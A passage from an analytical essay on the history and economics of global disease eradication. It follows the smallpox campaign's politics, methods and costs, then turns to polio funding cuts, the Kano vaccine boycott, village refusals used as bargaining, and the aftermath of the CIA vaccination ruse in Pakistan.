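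In *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010), the historian Erez Manela attributes the change to the Vietnam War and the failure of the malaria campaign. Johnson's government wanted a cheap and uncontroversial way to show goodwill towards poor countries, and American epidemiologists had come to regard smallpox as the best candidate for eradication. Officials presented the programme abroad as a way to rise above the Cold War, but at home one of them justified American health aid as a weapon against communism, which he said bred in disease and poverty.

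The Soviet Union wanted to stop importing cases, show its success in controlling disease and reduce American influence in WHO. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from a Washington think tank, treats US-Soviet rivalry as an obstacle in the early years and a major driver later, because both countries were competing for influence in the countries that had smallpox. Both also stood to save money at home by ending vaccination, so they had a reason to help even without the rivalry.

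Once the campaign was under way, the people running it mostly kept the rivalry out of their work. The Soviets had wanted one of their own scientists in charge and objected to Henderson, but in 1967 Dmitry Venediktov, who led their delegation, told him that they had "checked you out" and would support him. When some Soviet vaccine proved substandard, Henderson raised it privately. The unit sent patient specimens to laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow on alternate weeks. Manela warns that Henderson's memoirs make the relationship look smoother than the archives do, but he agrees that the campaign could hardly have begun without both powers. He thinks it helped that political leaders gave the campaign little attention after approving it, and that WHO could take credit that neither government would have conceded to the other.

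The bargain was easy in some respects. The Soviet Union supplied most of the vaccine, and the United States gave money and staff. Each had plenty of what it gave, and neither had to give up anything it valued or know what the other was doing at home. The campaign succeeded even though the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon during the same years.

### Finding cases instead of vaccinating everyone

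Like India, several other countries had tried to eliminate smallpox without success. They lacked supervisors, vehicles and reliable vaccine more than motivation. The original method was also hard for a weak health service to carry out, because it required vaccinating at least 80 per cent of people in every part of the country. Fenner and colleagues admit that this figure had no epidemiological basis and was what a well-run programme could be expected to achieve. Where the remaining 20 per cent lived close together, smallpox kept spreading among them. In 1964 the experts responded by raising the target to 100 per cent, which no large, poor country could reach.

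*Surveillance and containment* started from the patients instead. It worked in the following way:

1. Every hospital and dispensary reported each week whether it had seen a suspected case. Staff contacted those that sent nothing, because silence could mean either no smallpox or no reporting.
2. Where such reports were not enough, searchers went from village to village. In India they showed people a picture of a smallpox patient and asked about cases in the past two months. *Smallpox and its Eradication* lists whom they had to ask, including village leaders, watchmen, schoolchildren and people in tea shops and markets. They also visited houses in each part of a village and in its poorest section. A search took seven to ten days, and a supervisor checked some villages at random.
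3. When they found a case, a team asked when the patient had fallen ill, whether he or she had been vaccinated, and where the infection had come from. The last question could lead to an outbreak that nobody had reported.
4. The team isolated the patient and vaccinated the people who had been in close contact with him or her, then others living nearby.
5. If new cases appeared, the team treated each of them in the same way and looked for the contacts it had missed.

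Smallpox was unusually well suited to control by surveillance. Patients infected others only after the rash appeared, and then mainly people close to them. Ten to fourteen days passed between one generation of cases and the next, so a team that arrived a week late could still get ahead of the outbreak. Ehsan Shafa of WHO's smallpox unit wrote in *Control of Smallpox Epidemics by Surveillance* (1973) that these characteristics made surveillance "very simple".

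The formula for the critical vaccination level can be extended to show the difference. Suppose that R0 is 4 and that 60 per cent of the population is immune. Each patient infects 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 others, and the outbreak grows. Mass vaccination can stop it only by raising immunity to 75 per cent. If containment prevents a share s of the infections that each patient would otherwise cause, the outbreak shrinks when:

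(1 − p) × (1 − s) × R0 < 1

With these invented values, s has to exceed 37.5 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if nobody were immune. Earlier mass vaccination therefore still helped by making outbreaks smaller and slower, and so easier to contain. WHO's 1966 plan included both methods from the start.

With experience, the emphasis shifted from mass vaccination to surveillance and containment. Lane (2006), in *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*, dates this change in West Africa to 1968. Many national programmes resisted it because mass vaccination was familiar and few officials were used to having their results checked. Bhattacharya and Campani object to telling this story as one of American experts teaching everyone else, and the method did have earlier precedents. Zhdanov's report had recommended the system of the English city of Leicester, where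 strong opposition to compulsory vaccination in the nineteenth century had led officials to rely on prompt notification and isolation.

The change was decisive for the weakest countries. Vaccinating three-quarters of the people in every district requires a working health service everywhere, while containing outbreaks requires good teams only where there is smallpox, and there are fewer such places as the work succeeds. The new method therefore reduced what the least capable country had to do, which helps more in a weakest-link problem than any extra effort by the most capable country.

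### The last countries

By June 1973 smallpox remained endemic in only five countries: Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Indian and WHO staff then planned for more than 100,000 health workers to search all of India, monthly in the worst areas. They hoped to stop transmission as early as June 1974. Instead, India reported about 188,000 cases that year, partly because searchers were finding cases that would previously have gone unrecorded. Containment then caught up quickly, and India had its last case in May 1975.

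Cohen cites evidence that the Indian prime minister's enthusiasm for the campaign rose with each outbreak and faded as cases declined. The last country's incentive weakens similarly in Barrett's model, but in India the cause was voters' attention. J. R. D. Tata, the head of a large industrial group, helped persuade the prime minister to continue at a critical moment. His company also lent staff, vehicles and managers to the campaign in southern Bihar, where it had a steelworks, and that area was free of smallpox within six months.

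Bangladesh's last case, in October 1975, was also the last case anywhere of variola major, the severe form of smallpox. Ethiopia, which had a mild form, was harder to persuade. Its government had "absolutely no interest" in eradication, according to an account that Cohen quotes, and agreed to a programme only after an Austrian doctor close to the emperor intervened. Civil war then disrupted the work, but Ethiopia had its last case in August 1976. By then the virus had crossed into Somalia, which recorded more than 3,000 cases in 1977 before the last one in October.

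Ethiopia is the clearest example of a country that was among the last to join and had little to gain. Nobody threatened it, and a personal connection and outside staff were enough to bring it in. The programme required little of a government beyond permission and some health workers, which may explain Ethiopia's participation as much as the method of persuasion does.

Some governments hid the disease. Iran did not acknowledge an epidemic that began there in 1970, and the virus spread through Iraq to Yugoslavia in 1972. Somali officials at first concealed cases in the capital. Bhutan was so secretive that WHO did not know what its programme was doing until an acquaintance of Henderson's with access to the royal family established contact. WHO was not always frank either. Bhattacharya and Campani found that when its assessors reported in the mid-1960s that Afghanistan lacked political support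 for eradication, headquarters cut the criticism from drafts to avoid losing what support there was. An organisation that depends on persuasion has to choose between exposing a government and keeping its support, and WHO did some of each. Concealment was hard to sustain because smallpox left visible scars and infected travellers carried it to countries that would report it.

### Force

States took part voluntarily, but many individuals were compelled. The historian Paul Greenough documented the use of force in South Asia between 1973 and 1975, when the campaign was pursuing the last outbreaks there. Stanley Music, an epidemiologist in Bangladesh, told Greenough in testimony repeated by Cohen that vaccinators pulled women and children from under beds and out of latrines, and chased those who ran. "When they locked their doors, we broke down their doors and vaccinated them," Music recalled.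 In southern Bihar, the American doctor Lawrence Brilliant led a team that broke into a tribal leader's house at night and vaccinated him after a violent struggle. The man believed it was his religious duty to refuse.

Accounts differ on how common this was. Manela calls physical force atypical and describes resistance as scattered acts by individuals. Bhattacharya and Campani, summarising Greenough, describe resistance in South Asia as wide-ranging and often powerful. Henderson dismissed most reports of resistance as excuses by lazy health officers. A study in Dahomey (now Benin) and Togo found that traditional beliefs explained refusal poorly. People in remote areas often distrusted vaccinators because they associated visiting officials with taxes and conscription.

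Those who defended compulsion argued that one refusal could endanger many people, and that the programme needed enough coverage to protect everyone. One historian Cohen quotes adds that officials generally used organised compulsion with great care and after broad political agreement. Containment weakens the coverage argument, because it had replaced mass vaccination so that a country would not need to reach everybody. A better defence is that a few people matter a great deal under containment. Someone who has been in close contact with a patient may carry the infection to the next village and, with smallpox nearly gone, could prolong the campaign for the whole world.

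Even so, that would justify isolating a contact who refused vaccination, as Leicester had done, before it would justify breaking down doors. Nobody has shown that the raids were necessary, and they could have driven families to hide patients. Manela connects the raids to the goal of eradication. A control programme can tolerate some refusals, but a programme that aims for zero cases has to overcome each one by negotiation or force.

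### How to prove that a disease is gone

International commissions had been certifying countries as free of smallpox since 1973, but nobody could know in October 1977 that the case in Somalia was the last. A country's report of no smallpox proved little unless its surveillance was good enough to have found a case, so health workers searched worldwide for two more years.

With 10 to 14 days between generations, a chain of infection that survived for two years would have had to pass through at least 50 generations of patients without anyone noticing. Even if surveillance had only a one-in-ten chance of detecting each generation, the chance of missing all 50 would be about half of one per cent. This calculation assumes that each generation could be detected independently, which would not hold in a place that no searcher ever visited, so coverage mattered as much as duration. *Rethinking malaria*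 (Ohiri, Aniebo and Akinlade, 2022) reports that searches in India reached 90 per cent of houses every two months. Programmes also offered money to anyone who reported a case, and laboratories tested specimens from suspected patients.

The Global Commission for the Certification of Smallpox Eradication reviewed the results in Geneva and signed its certificate on 9 December 1979. The Assembly declared the world free of smallpox in May 1980. Australian virologist Frank Fenner chaired the commission and Henderson was a member, so it was not fully independent of the campaign it judged. The commission also had to wait for information, because WHO did not have adequate communication with every country until 1979. The Horn of Africa and China were the last to be certified.

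The years since have provided stronger evidence that smallpox is gone. No natural case has appeared in nearly fifty years, even though countries stopped vaccinating, which would have let any surviving virus spread more easily. The only later outbreak came from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, in 1978.

### How narrow the success was

Smallpox was easier to eradicate than most diseases. It had no animal host, and almost everyone without immunity who caught it developed a rash that villagers could recognise. One dose of vaccine gave long-lasting protection, and the freeze-dried form survived tropical heat.

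Henderson found the work "infinitely more difficult" than he had imagined, and he and his co-authors insist that success was never certain, even in the last years. They describe chronic shortages of money and vaccine, and work interrupted by floods, famines and four civil wars. In 18 countries of West and Central Africa, governments changed 23 times in four years. The organisers had an interest in describing their task as hard, but the history partly supports them. Jenner's vaccine had existed since 1796, yet smallpox was still killing two million people a year in 1967.

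The 1966 vote probably put eradication at less risk than it seems. If Candau's budget had failed, the campaign would likely have started more slowly, with one of the smaller sums that France and the United States had proposed. Smallpox also spread slowly enough to allow for delay, and a country that lost a year to war could resume searching for cases when the fighting eased. The campaign could easily have missed 1977, but as long as WHO and the two superpowers were willing to keep going, a delay would have meant more deaths and more years of vaccination, not necessarily failure.

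## Who paid for the countries that could not

The smallpox campaign cost about $23 million a year between 1967 and 1979, or roughly $300 million in all. According to *Eradicating Smallpox*, a case study by the Center for Global Development, international donors gave $98 million and the countries that had the disease paid the other $200 million. The poorest participants therefore paid two-thirds of the cost. Rich countries were slow to pay even the remaining third, though they stood to make an enormous return on it.

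### What a rich country gets back

By the late 1960s smallpox no longer spread in the United States, but the country had to keep vaccinating against it until the disease was eradicated abroad. In 1968 it spent $92.8 million on about 14 million vaccinations. The vaccine caused complications in some 8,000 people, of whom nine died and four were permanently disabled. Time off work and other indirect costs brought the total to about $150 million, or 75 cents per American.

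A rich country that pays to control a disease abroad is giving aid, because it still has to vaccinate at home. Barrett's example is measles, which was killing about 750,000 children a year in developing countries when he wrote in 2004. If the rich country pays for eradication instead, it can stop vaccinating. It also does not have to bear the whole cost, because a poor country has its own reasons to control the disease, and the donor pays only for reducing cases from that level to zero.

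To compare a single cost with a saving that recurs every year for ever, economists divide the annual saving by the discount rate. Smallpox was costing the world about $1.35 billion a year. Rich countries' vaccination accounted for $350 million of that, and the rest was the burden on developing countries, mostly the lost work of people who died. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, ending the disease was worth $1.35 billion ÷ 0.03, or $45 billion. Barrett divides this by the $100 million of international money and gets a ratio of 450 to 1. The answer changes with what one counts:

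| What is counted | Saving per year | Discount rate | Value today | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world's saving against donors' money | $1.35 billion | 3% | $45 billion | $100 million | 450 |
| The world's saving against all the money | $1.35 billion | 3% | $45 billion | $300 million | 150 |
| The same at a higher discount rate | $1.35 billion | 5% | $27 billion | $300 million | 90 |
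| Rich countries' vaccination alone against donors' money | $350 million | 3% | $11.7 billion | $100 million | 117 |
| The American saving against donors' money | $150 million | 3% | $5 billion | $100 million | 50 |

The ratio of 450 leaves out what the endemic countries spent. Including all their spending gives 150, which is somewhat too low, because those countries were already spending about $10 million a year on smallpox vaccination and would have continued. A year earlier, in *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett had reported a ratio of about 90 and cited an unpublished manuscript for the calculation. He probably used the full $300 million and a discount rate of 5 per cent, which together give exactly 90.

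The burden of smallpox on developing countries is the least certain figure. The Center for Global Development cites an estimate that the disease cost India about $700 million a year in lost output, while Barrett puts India's gain from eradication at about the same as the American gain of $150 million. The calculations also count the savings as starting immediately, and a ten-year delay would reduce their value by about a quarter. The donors' spending was still justified, because rich countries' savings on their own vaccination were more than a hundred times as large.

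With a return of 50 to 1, the United States would have gained even if it had paid the entire international bill alone, which is why Barrett regards smallpox eradication as an equilibrium. On paper, the same was true of any rich country with more than four million people. At American costs per head, a country of four million would have saved $3 million a year, which is worth $100 million when discounted at 3 per cent.

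### Why they paid so little

Henderson, quoted by Barrett, recalled that cash gifts from all donors totaled less than $200,000 a year in the first seven years of the intensified smallpox campaign. The United States was spending more than that every day on its own smallpox vaccinations.

Most of the help came in kind. The Soviet Union, the main supplier of vaccine, had promised 25 million doses in 1958 to start the programme, and the United States backed a programme in western and central Africa. The campaign therefore depended on what donors could spare. In 1963 India's mass vaccination ran into trouble because too little freeze-dried vaccine arrived. The bifurcated (forked) needle later eased the shortage by making each vial of vaccine go four times as far. It cost half a cent and could be sterilised and reused hundreds of times.

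Money remained short until the end. The United States gave more than any other country, but Barrett notes that the campaign met its needs only after others, especially Sweden, contributed.

He offers two explanations. One is that each government held back because it hoped others would pay and believed that the cost of a shared benefit should be shared. Having so many countries that could have paid alone would have made waiting more tempting, since each could expect another to lose patience first. The other explanation, already mentioned, is the lack of a domestic lobby.

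WHO's dues oblige every member to pay, so no country has to fear paying while others wait. If only that fear had been holding American officials back, they should have welcomed the larger smallpox budget in the 1966 vote. Instead they proposed a smaller one. This suggests that they did not regard smallpox eradication as an investment at all, and that the lack of a lobby explains their reluctance better than waiting for others to pay does.

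They also doubted that eradication would work, because the malaria campaign was failing. But with benefits at 50 times the cost, paying the whole bill made sense for the United States if the chance of success was better than one in fifty. Barrett adds that contributions stayed small even after the campaign had shown that smallpox could be eradicated. Doubt may therefore explain the late start, but not the shortages of the 1970s.

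### Who has paid for polio

The polio campaign has had a lobby from the start in Rotary International, a worldwide association of service clubs. Rotary took up polio vaccination in 1985, three years before the World Health Assembly adopted the goal of eradication. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) runs the campaign, and its partners are now Rotary, WHO, the UN children's agency UNICEF, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Gates Foundation and the vaccine fund Gavi.

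GPEI's *Contributions to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, 1985-2024* (2025) puts total funds at $21.8 billion. Prices have risen about sevenfold since the early 1970s, so the smallpox campaign would cost roughly $2 billion today, and polio eradication has cost at least ten times as much.

| Source of money, 1985–2024 | Billion dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Donor governments | 8.9 | 41% |
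| Gates Foundation | 6.2 | 28% |
| Rotary, without Gates matching money | 1.4 | 6% |
| Other private donors | 1.1 | 5% |
| Development banks and UN agencies | 2.4 | 11% |
| Affected countries' own funds | 1.8 | 8% |

Rotary's official total is twice as high, at $2.8 billion, because the Gates Foundation adds two dollars to each dollar that Rotary's members now raise, and Rotary passes on all three dollars. The government share is somewhat too low because since 2013 GPEI has counted only the part of American spending that goes through WHO and UNICEF.

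Affected countries paid two-thirds of the cost of smallpox eradication but only 8 per cent of the polio funding in the table. The real difference is smaller, partly because much of the money listed under development banks consists of loans to India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Counting the main loans as contributions from the affected countries raises their share to roughly 15 per cent. India has also paid for its own programme since 2013, outside GPEI's budget. The table also leaves out some of what governments spend locally. Barrett reported in 2004 that even the poorest countries were paying between a quarter and a half of the cost of the work on their own territory.

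Some of the loans are conditional side payments. Between 2011 and 2018, Japan's development agency lent Pakistan and Nigeria $192 million for vaccine and campaigns. The Gates Foundation repaid the loan if the country met agreed performance targets, but otherwise the country owed the money. GPEI (2026) also lists $412 million of World Bank loans to the two countries that donors turned into grants. Pakistan's loans from the Islamic Development Bank, worth $547 million by 2024, are less generous because Pakistan has to repay the principal. The Gates Foundation covers the interest as long as Pakistan meets the conditions.

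### Free riding among donors

GPEI's figures are better evidence of free riding than anything in the smallpox record, because they cover many rich countries over forty years. Britain gave $1.78 billion. France, whose economy is about the same size, gave $45 million, as did Italy. Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000 people, gave $24 million. Russia, whose Soviet predecessor had been a main sponsor of smallpox eradication, gave $33 million, none of it after 2012. China's only recorded contribution is $2.4 million worth of vaccine for Pakistan. France and Italy also contribute through the European Union, but its total of about $480 million is too small to close their gap with Britain.

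Rotary has clubs in France and Italy as well as in Britain, so having a lobby does not explain the difference between them. A lobby may have mattered more in the United States. Barrett credits Rotary and other foundations with putting domestic pressure on governments and reducing what governments had to pay. American funding rose from $132 million in 2006 to $265 million in 2024, with few interruptions. The Gates Foundation became the largest single donor over the same years, so private money did not simply replace American public money.

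British money was far less dependable. Britain gave $178 million in 2013 and $93 million in 2020. It had promised more at a conference in 2019, and GPEI had begun to build that money into its plans (GPEI 2021) when the government proposed a 95 per cent cut for 2021. Britain gave $7 million that year, $24 million in 2022, and $18 million in each of the next two years.

A shortfall of this kind does particular damage to an eradication campaign. As in ordinary health care, fewer people get treated when a donor withdraws, but a withdrawal near the end of eradication also delays the point at which everyone can stop paying. This had already happened in a small way in 2003, when lack of money forced the polio campaign to cancel or postpone activities for the first time since 1999.

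### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

According to GPEI's *Financial Resource Requirements*, its board approved a $6.9 billion budget for 2022 to 2029 in October 2024. A year later the plan was $1.7 billion short. Geo News' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* quotes a spokesperson who blamed a general retreat from foreign aid, led by the United States, with Germany and Britain also making cuts.

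The American cuts to polio funding in 2025 fell hardest on WHO, which has coordinated the eradication campaign since 1988. For 2024 Congress had provided $180 million for polio through the CDC and $85 million through USAID, the foreign aid agency. After the new administration announced in early 2025 that it would leave WHO and freeze foreign aid, USAID terminated its polio funding to WHO and the CDC suspended its own. GPEI expected no new money for WHO from either agency and warned that WHO might have to return unspent funds. American polio funding was still reaching UNICEF in April 2025.

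In its action plan for 2026, GPEI (2025) cut that year's budget from a planned $1.1 billion to $786 million. The budget for the two endemic countries, Afghanistan and Pakistan, fell by 18 per cent. The budget for responding to outbreaks elsewhere fell by 26 per cent, and the surveillance budget for WHO's African and Eastern Mediterranean regions fell by 34 per cent.

Pakistan, Afghanistan and the outbreak programme expected to save between $111 million and $119 million, just over a third of the reduction, by working more cheaply, for example with fewer supervisors and shorter training. To save much of the rest, GPEI planned to replace many nationwide vaccination campaigns with smaller regional ones, hold fewer campaigns in some places, and leave some outbreaks without a full response. In lower-risk areas, it also reduced staff training and visits to clinics to look for unreported cases. Fifteen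 countries kept direct support for surveillance, while others, which had sometimes received money for field work, would get nothing.

Protecting the endemic countries makes sense for a weakest-link good, but the weakest link can change, and a campaign that searches less in other countries will be slower to notice the change. GPEI acknowledges that countries without support face the greatest risk of missed transmission. It also lists the risk that governments told to wait their turn will decide they can "ease off".

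Donors meeting in Abu Dhabi in December 2025 pledged $1.9 billion. About $1.2 billion of this was new, which left a gap of $439 million. GPEI's *Investing in Humanity* (2025) lists the pledges, and the Gates Foundation's $1.2 billion is almost two-thirds of the total. Pakistan, which still had polio, pledged $154 million. That was more than the combined pledges of all the rich governments on the list, which were the United States ($46 million), Germany ($62 million), Japan and Luxembourg. However, Pakistan had borrowed much of its earlier contribution.

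In March 2026 Britain ended its funding for GPEI. The government said it was directing money to the most effective international organisations (Ravelo, 2026, *UK axes funding for Pandemic Fund and Global Polio Eradication Initiative*). A week later, poliovirus was detected in Britain again, according to the ONE Campaign's *Poliovirus detected in UK for the second time this year*. Rotary's British and Irish branch, Rotary GB&I, protested, but the decision still stood in October, when *World Polio Day* (Levin, 2026) reported doctors' warnings about it.

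Britain looks like a free rider because it stopped paying GPEI to fight polio abroad while it was improving surveillance and vaccination at home. The government disputes this. Global Health NOW's *UK cuts imperil polio eradication* (2026) reports that the government has promised to keep supporting polio work through Gavi and WHO.

Other health programmes lost money too. PMNCH's *Global Funding Crisis Deepens* (2026), from a partnership for the health of mothers and children, cites projections that health aid will fall by 29 to 46 per cent between 2024 and 2026. GPEI's cut of about 30 per cent is near the low end of that range. *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that Germany's draft budget for 2027 reduces global health spending again while defence spending rises. Polio fared about the same as programmes that offer donors no return, whereas it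 should have fared worse if each government had been counting on others to finish eradication. Governments fund eradication from their aid budgets, and when those shrink, the prospect of future savings at home does little to protect eradication funding.

### Whether finishing is still worth the money

In 2004 Barrett used an American official's 1998 estimate that ending polio vaccination would save the world $1.5 billion a year. Discounted at 3 per cent, those savings are worth $50 billion, a little more than twice what the polio campaign has spent so far. By the same calculation, the smallpox campaign returned 150 times its cost.

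Past spending, however, has no bearing on whether to continue. Four more years at the 2026 budget would cost about $3.1 billion. Spending the 2026 budget every year without ever finishing would be equivalent to paying $26 billion today. Both figures are rough, and the second overstates the savings from eradication because some surveillance has to continue after the last case. They still favour finishing, as did Thompson's 2007 comparison, provided that the campaign can finish. It has missed every deadline so far, including its latest target of stopping wild polio by June 2026.

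The case for any one donor to finance polio eradication alone is much weaker than it was for smallpox. The same estimate put the American share of the savings at $230 million a year, worth about $7.7 billion. To gain by paying the remaining $3.1 billion alone, the United States would need a chance of success above 40 per cent, or about 20 per cent if the savings have grown with inflation. For smallpox, a 2 per cent chance was enough. The savings also depend on ending vaccination, but GPEI is currently urging countries to give more doses of the injected vaccine.

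Rotary International's *Working together for a polio-free world* (2026) warns that polio could paralyse as many as 200,000 children a year within ten years if the eradication effort fails. Rotary is not a neutral source, and the figure is an upper limit. If the figure is right, the 2026 budget works out to about $4,000 per case of paralysis prevented. But this calculation assumes that the alternative to eradication is letting polio return, and a well-run control programme would prevent many of those cases for less than eradication costs.

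Money spent on eradication could also go to other health needs. Donors gain from eradicating a disease they already vaccinate against, even if other diseases do more harm in poor countries. A campaign that appeals to donors' self-interest may therefore draw health workers and government attention towards the donors' priorities. Pakistan's loans worsen this problem, because the government must repay the principal with money it could have spent on other care.

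Polio spending does pay for some of that other care. More than 40 per cent of the outbreak campaigns in 2024 also delivered other vaccines, health services or incentives to attend, and GPEI expects its surveillance cuts to make other vaccine-preventable diseases harder to detect. Poor countries have therefore come to rely on a network that donors built to eradicate polio and always intended to close. *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built* (Adepoju, 2026) describes governments deciding which parts of it to keep as funding declines, while wild polio is still spreading.

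## Polio where vaccination is blocked or refused

Wild polio survives where vaccinators cannot reach enough children, even though donors have supplied these places with vaccine and money for decades. In northern Nigeria in 2003, state governors stopped vaccination against the federal government's wishes. In Pakistan's tribal areas, where the government had little control, militants stopped it. In Afghanistan, the government accepts the vaccine but restricts who may deliver it and how.

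### An infection that mostly leaves no trace

Polio is much harder to see than smallpox. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, and most of the others cause no symptoms at all. The 52 cases of wild polio in 2025 therefore represent something like 10,000 infections. The chance that n infections paralyse nobody is:

(1 − 1/200)ⁿ

About one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis. At that rate, the chance that no one is paralysed is 37 per cent after 200 infections and 5 per cent after 600, so an outbreak can infect hundreds of people before a doctor notices it.

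Health services look for the virus in two ways. Clinics report every child whose limbs suddenly go limp, whatever the apparent cause, and a laboratory tests the child for poliovirus. Staff also regularly sample sewage, because infected people shed the virus in their faeces. Pakistan has more than 12,500 sites that report paralysis and 127 that sample sewage, according to *WHO sees 'historic opportunity' to end polio in Pakistan* (Ahmed, 2026).

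Sewage testing can find polio in a place with no patients. A sample taken in Hamburg in October 2025 contained wild poliovirus related to strains from Afghanistan, although Germany had no known case. But a positive sample shows only that somebody upstream was infected, not who, so health workers cannot isolate that person or vaccinate their contacts.

Polio campaigns therefore cannot rely on surveillance and containment as the smallpox campaign did. By the time a child is paralysed, the virus has usually spread to other people. The campaign has to immunise more than the critical 83 per cent of young children in every district, and the oral vaccine takes several doses to protect a child reliably. Vaccinators return to the same homes several times a year, and anyone who can keep them out, from a governor to a parent, can affect whether polio is eradicated worldwide.

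### The boycott in Kano

In mid-2003 the Supreme Council for Sharia in Nigeria, an umbrella group of Muslim organisations, announced that the polio vaccine could reduce fertility and cause AIDS. Three northern governors banned the vaccine in their states, and two more soon followed. Four of the five states resumed vaccination within a few months, but Kano's ban lasted about a year.

The claims were false, but people in Kano had reasons for distrust. The American drug company Pfizer had tested a new meningitis antibiotic on children there in 1996, and the trial had left lasting suspicion of Western medicine. In the 1980s the federal government had also adopted a policy of no more than four children per woman, and some northerners thought the vaccine was a way to enforce it. In 2003 only 8 per cent of northerners used modern health services, compared with 64 per cent of people in the south.

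*Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops affect the polio vaccination coverage in Kenya in 2015?* uses this history to explain why a similar boycott failed in Kenya, where bishops also alleged that the vaccine contained a contraceptive. The explanation is plausible, but it may have mattered as much that Kenya's bishops could only advise parents to refuse, while Nigeria's governors could stop the campaign.

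In October 2003 the federal government tried to settle the matter by setting up a committee, which sent vaccine samples abroad for testing. The Sharia council rejected its report, saying that Muslims were not properly represented. The government then appointed a second committee that included members of another Muslim organisation, but the council demanded its own nominees instead. *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (Jegede, 2007) quotes the Kano government's defence of its ban in January 2004, when polio had already risen by 30 per cent. The Kano government called the ban the "lesser of two evils", arguing that losing a few children to polio was better than making vast numbers of girls infertile.

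Kano's government believed that the vaccine would sterilise a generation of girls, so it saw the cost of vaccinating, c in Barrett's model, as enormous. It was neither waiting for assurance that others would act nor taking advantage of its neighbours' vaccination, so its position fits neither of the games described earlier. No side payment could have made up for the harm it feared, and a generous offer might have deepened its suspicion. Somebody had to change the belief, and the federal government could not because Kano did not trust the people chosen by federal officials to judge the vaccine.

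People whom Kano trusted had more success. Kaufmann and Feldbaum (2009), in *Diplomacy And The Polio Immunization Boycott In Northern Nigeria*, trace the efforts of GPEI, the United Nations and the American government, and conclude that scientific evidence and pressure from political allies and religious authorities together ended the boycott. The campaign also began buying vaccine from Indonesia, a largely Muslim country. This probably made it easier for Kano's leaders to change course, since they could accept a different vaccine without admitting they had been wrong about the old one.

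By then the virus had spread widely. Between 2002 and 2006, 20 countries that had been free of polio imported strains originating in Nigeria, according to *Wild poliovirus type 1 and type 3 importations* (2009), a CDC report. The longest route led from Nigeria to Chad, then to Sudan, and from there to the Arabian Peninsula and Indonesia, according to HCPLive, a medical news site. Indonesia, whose vaccine helped to end the boycott, had one of the worst outbreaks, with 299 cases. Yemen had 478, Somalia 154 and Sudan 146. GPEI spent more than $500 million responding to the outbreaks, more than the entire smallpox campaign had cost in the prices of its day.

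The boycott caused only part of this. CDC investigators dated one importation, into Burkina Faso, to 2002, and the virus reached Chad in August 2003, only about a month after the first bans. Even before the boycott, too few children in northern Nigeria were being vaccinated to stop polio. The boycott made the problem much worse, and its effects lasted after Kano ended it. Nigeria had 202 polio cases in 2002 and 1,143 in 2006.

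Cases in Nigeria fell sharply in 2009, when the campaign won over the north's traditional rulers. WHO certified Africa free of wild polio in 2020.

### How refusal wins concessions

Whole villages in northern Nigeria still turned polio vaccinators away long after most parents had stopped fearing the vaccine. Grossman, Phillips and Rosenzweig (2017) argue in *Opportunistic Accountability* that the villages were bargaining. Surveys in 2014 found that at least 95 per cent of caregivers in five northern states thought the polio drops were a good idea, and fewer than 1 per cent of households refused individually. Yet in Giwa, a local government area in Kaduna state, the researchers could not find a village that had never refused as a group.

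They collected the reasons for every known group refusal in Giwa between January and April 2015. Only one of the 30 settlements complained about the vaccination itself, saying there had been too many rounds. Most of the others wanted things such as a road, electricity or school repairs, and one was angry about a stolen goat. In Kano state, 32 of the 44 settlements that refused between April and December were protesting because they had not received mosquito nets. The workers bringing the vaccine were the same ones who had handed out the nets.

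A village that wants the polio vaccine can still gain by refusing it until the government provides something else, because vaccinators come back every few months and delay hurts the government more than the village. In a single encounter, refusing would be irrational, since the government could wait for the village to give in. Suppose that each missed round is a loss of 10 for the government and 1 for the village, and that an electricity line would cost the government 30 and be worth 30 to the village. If the government expects the refusal to last more than three rounds, it loses less by building the line. The village's threat to hold out that long is credible because it cares less about polio than the government does, and would give up only 3 or 4 to gain 30.

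Unguwa Lalle, a farming village of about 1,750 people, had written formal letters asking for electricity and got nothing. Around 2010 it began refusing polio vaccinators, and kept them out for five rounds, or more than a year. "Seeing the opportunity of the vaccination campaign, we decided to take advantage of it," one village leader told the researchers. The deputy governor visited, and in 2011 the governor of Kaduna became the first governor ever to do so. He promised electricity, and the village let the vaccinators in. Poles and wires arrived, but the village got a transformer only after another year and a second refusal.

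Officials with a target of zero are especially vulnerable to this tactic because they cannot skip a village. Foreign pressure on Nigeria also gave the villages more leverage by making the government more anxious to finish. Parents in India have similarly held out for a safer railway crossing, and community leaders in Pakistan have boycotted the vaccine to get electricity. The country in the earlier example that held out for more than it needed was using the same kind of leverage.

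Concessions to one community can encourage others to refuse. Turawa, a nearby town, refused vaccination after seeing the tactic work elsewhere. Nigeria responded by offering more before anyone asked, sending doctors and nurses to hold one-day clinics, known as health camps, in areas where refusals were common. By 2014, Kano's government was providing 2,000 of them a month. The camps were side payments to villages rather than countries, and they probably did more good than the sweets and soap that vaccinators had offered before.

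Grossman and colleagues chose places where refusal was common, so their evidence shows that such bargaining can work but not how often it does. Bargaining also depends on the government preferring a deal to force. In Nigeria, politicians were used to trading favours for support, and donors discouraged coercion.

### Pakistan after the CIA's vaccination drive

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive there, hoping to obtain DNA from children in the house. Afridi's team gave a first dose in a poor neighbourhood, then moved to bin Laden's part of town when the second dose was due. The plan apparently failed, but American forces killed bin Laden in May. *The Guardian* exposed the drive in July.

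The drive had nothing to do with polio, but it gave militants a true story about vaccinators working for foreign spies. In June 2012 the commander Hafiz Gul Bahadur banned polio vaccination in North Waziristan, a tribal area on the Afghan border, until the United States stopped its drone strikes. A commander in South Waziristan did the same. In December gunmen killed nine polio workers within a few days. Pakistan's cases rose from 58 in 2012 to 306 in 2014.

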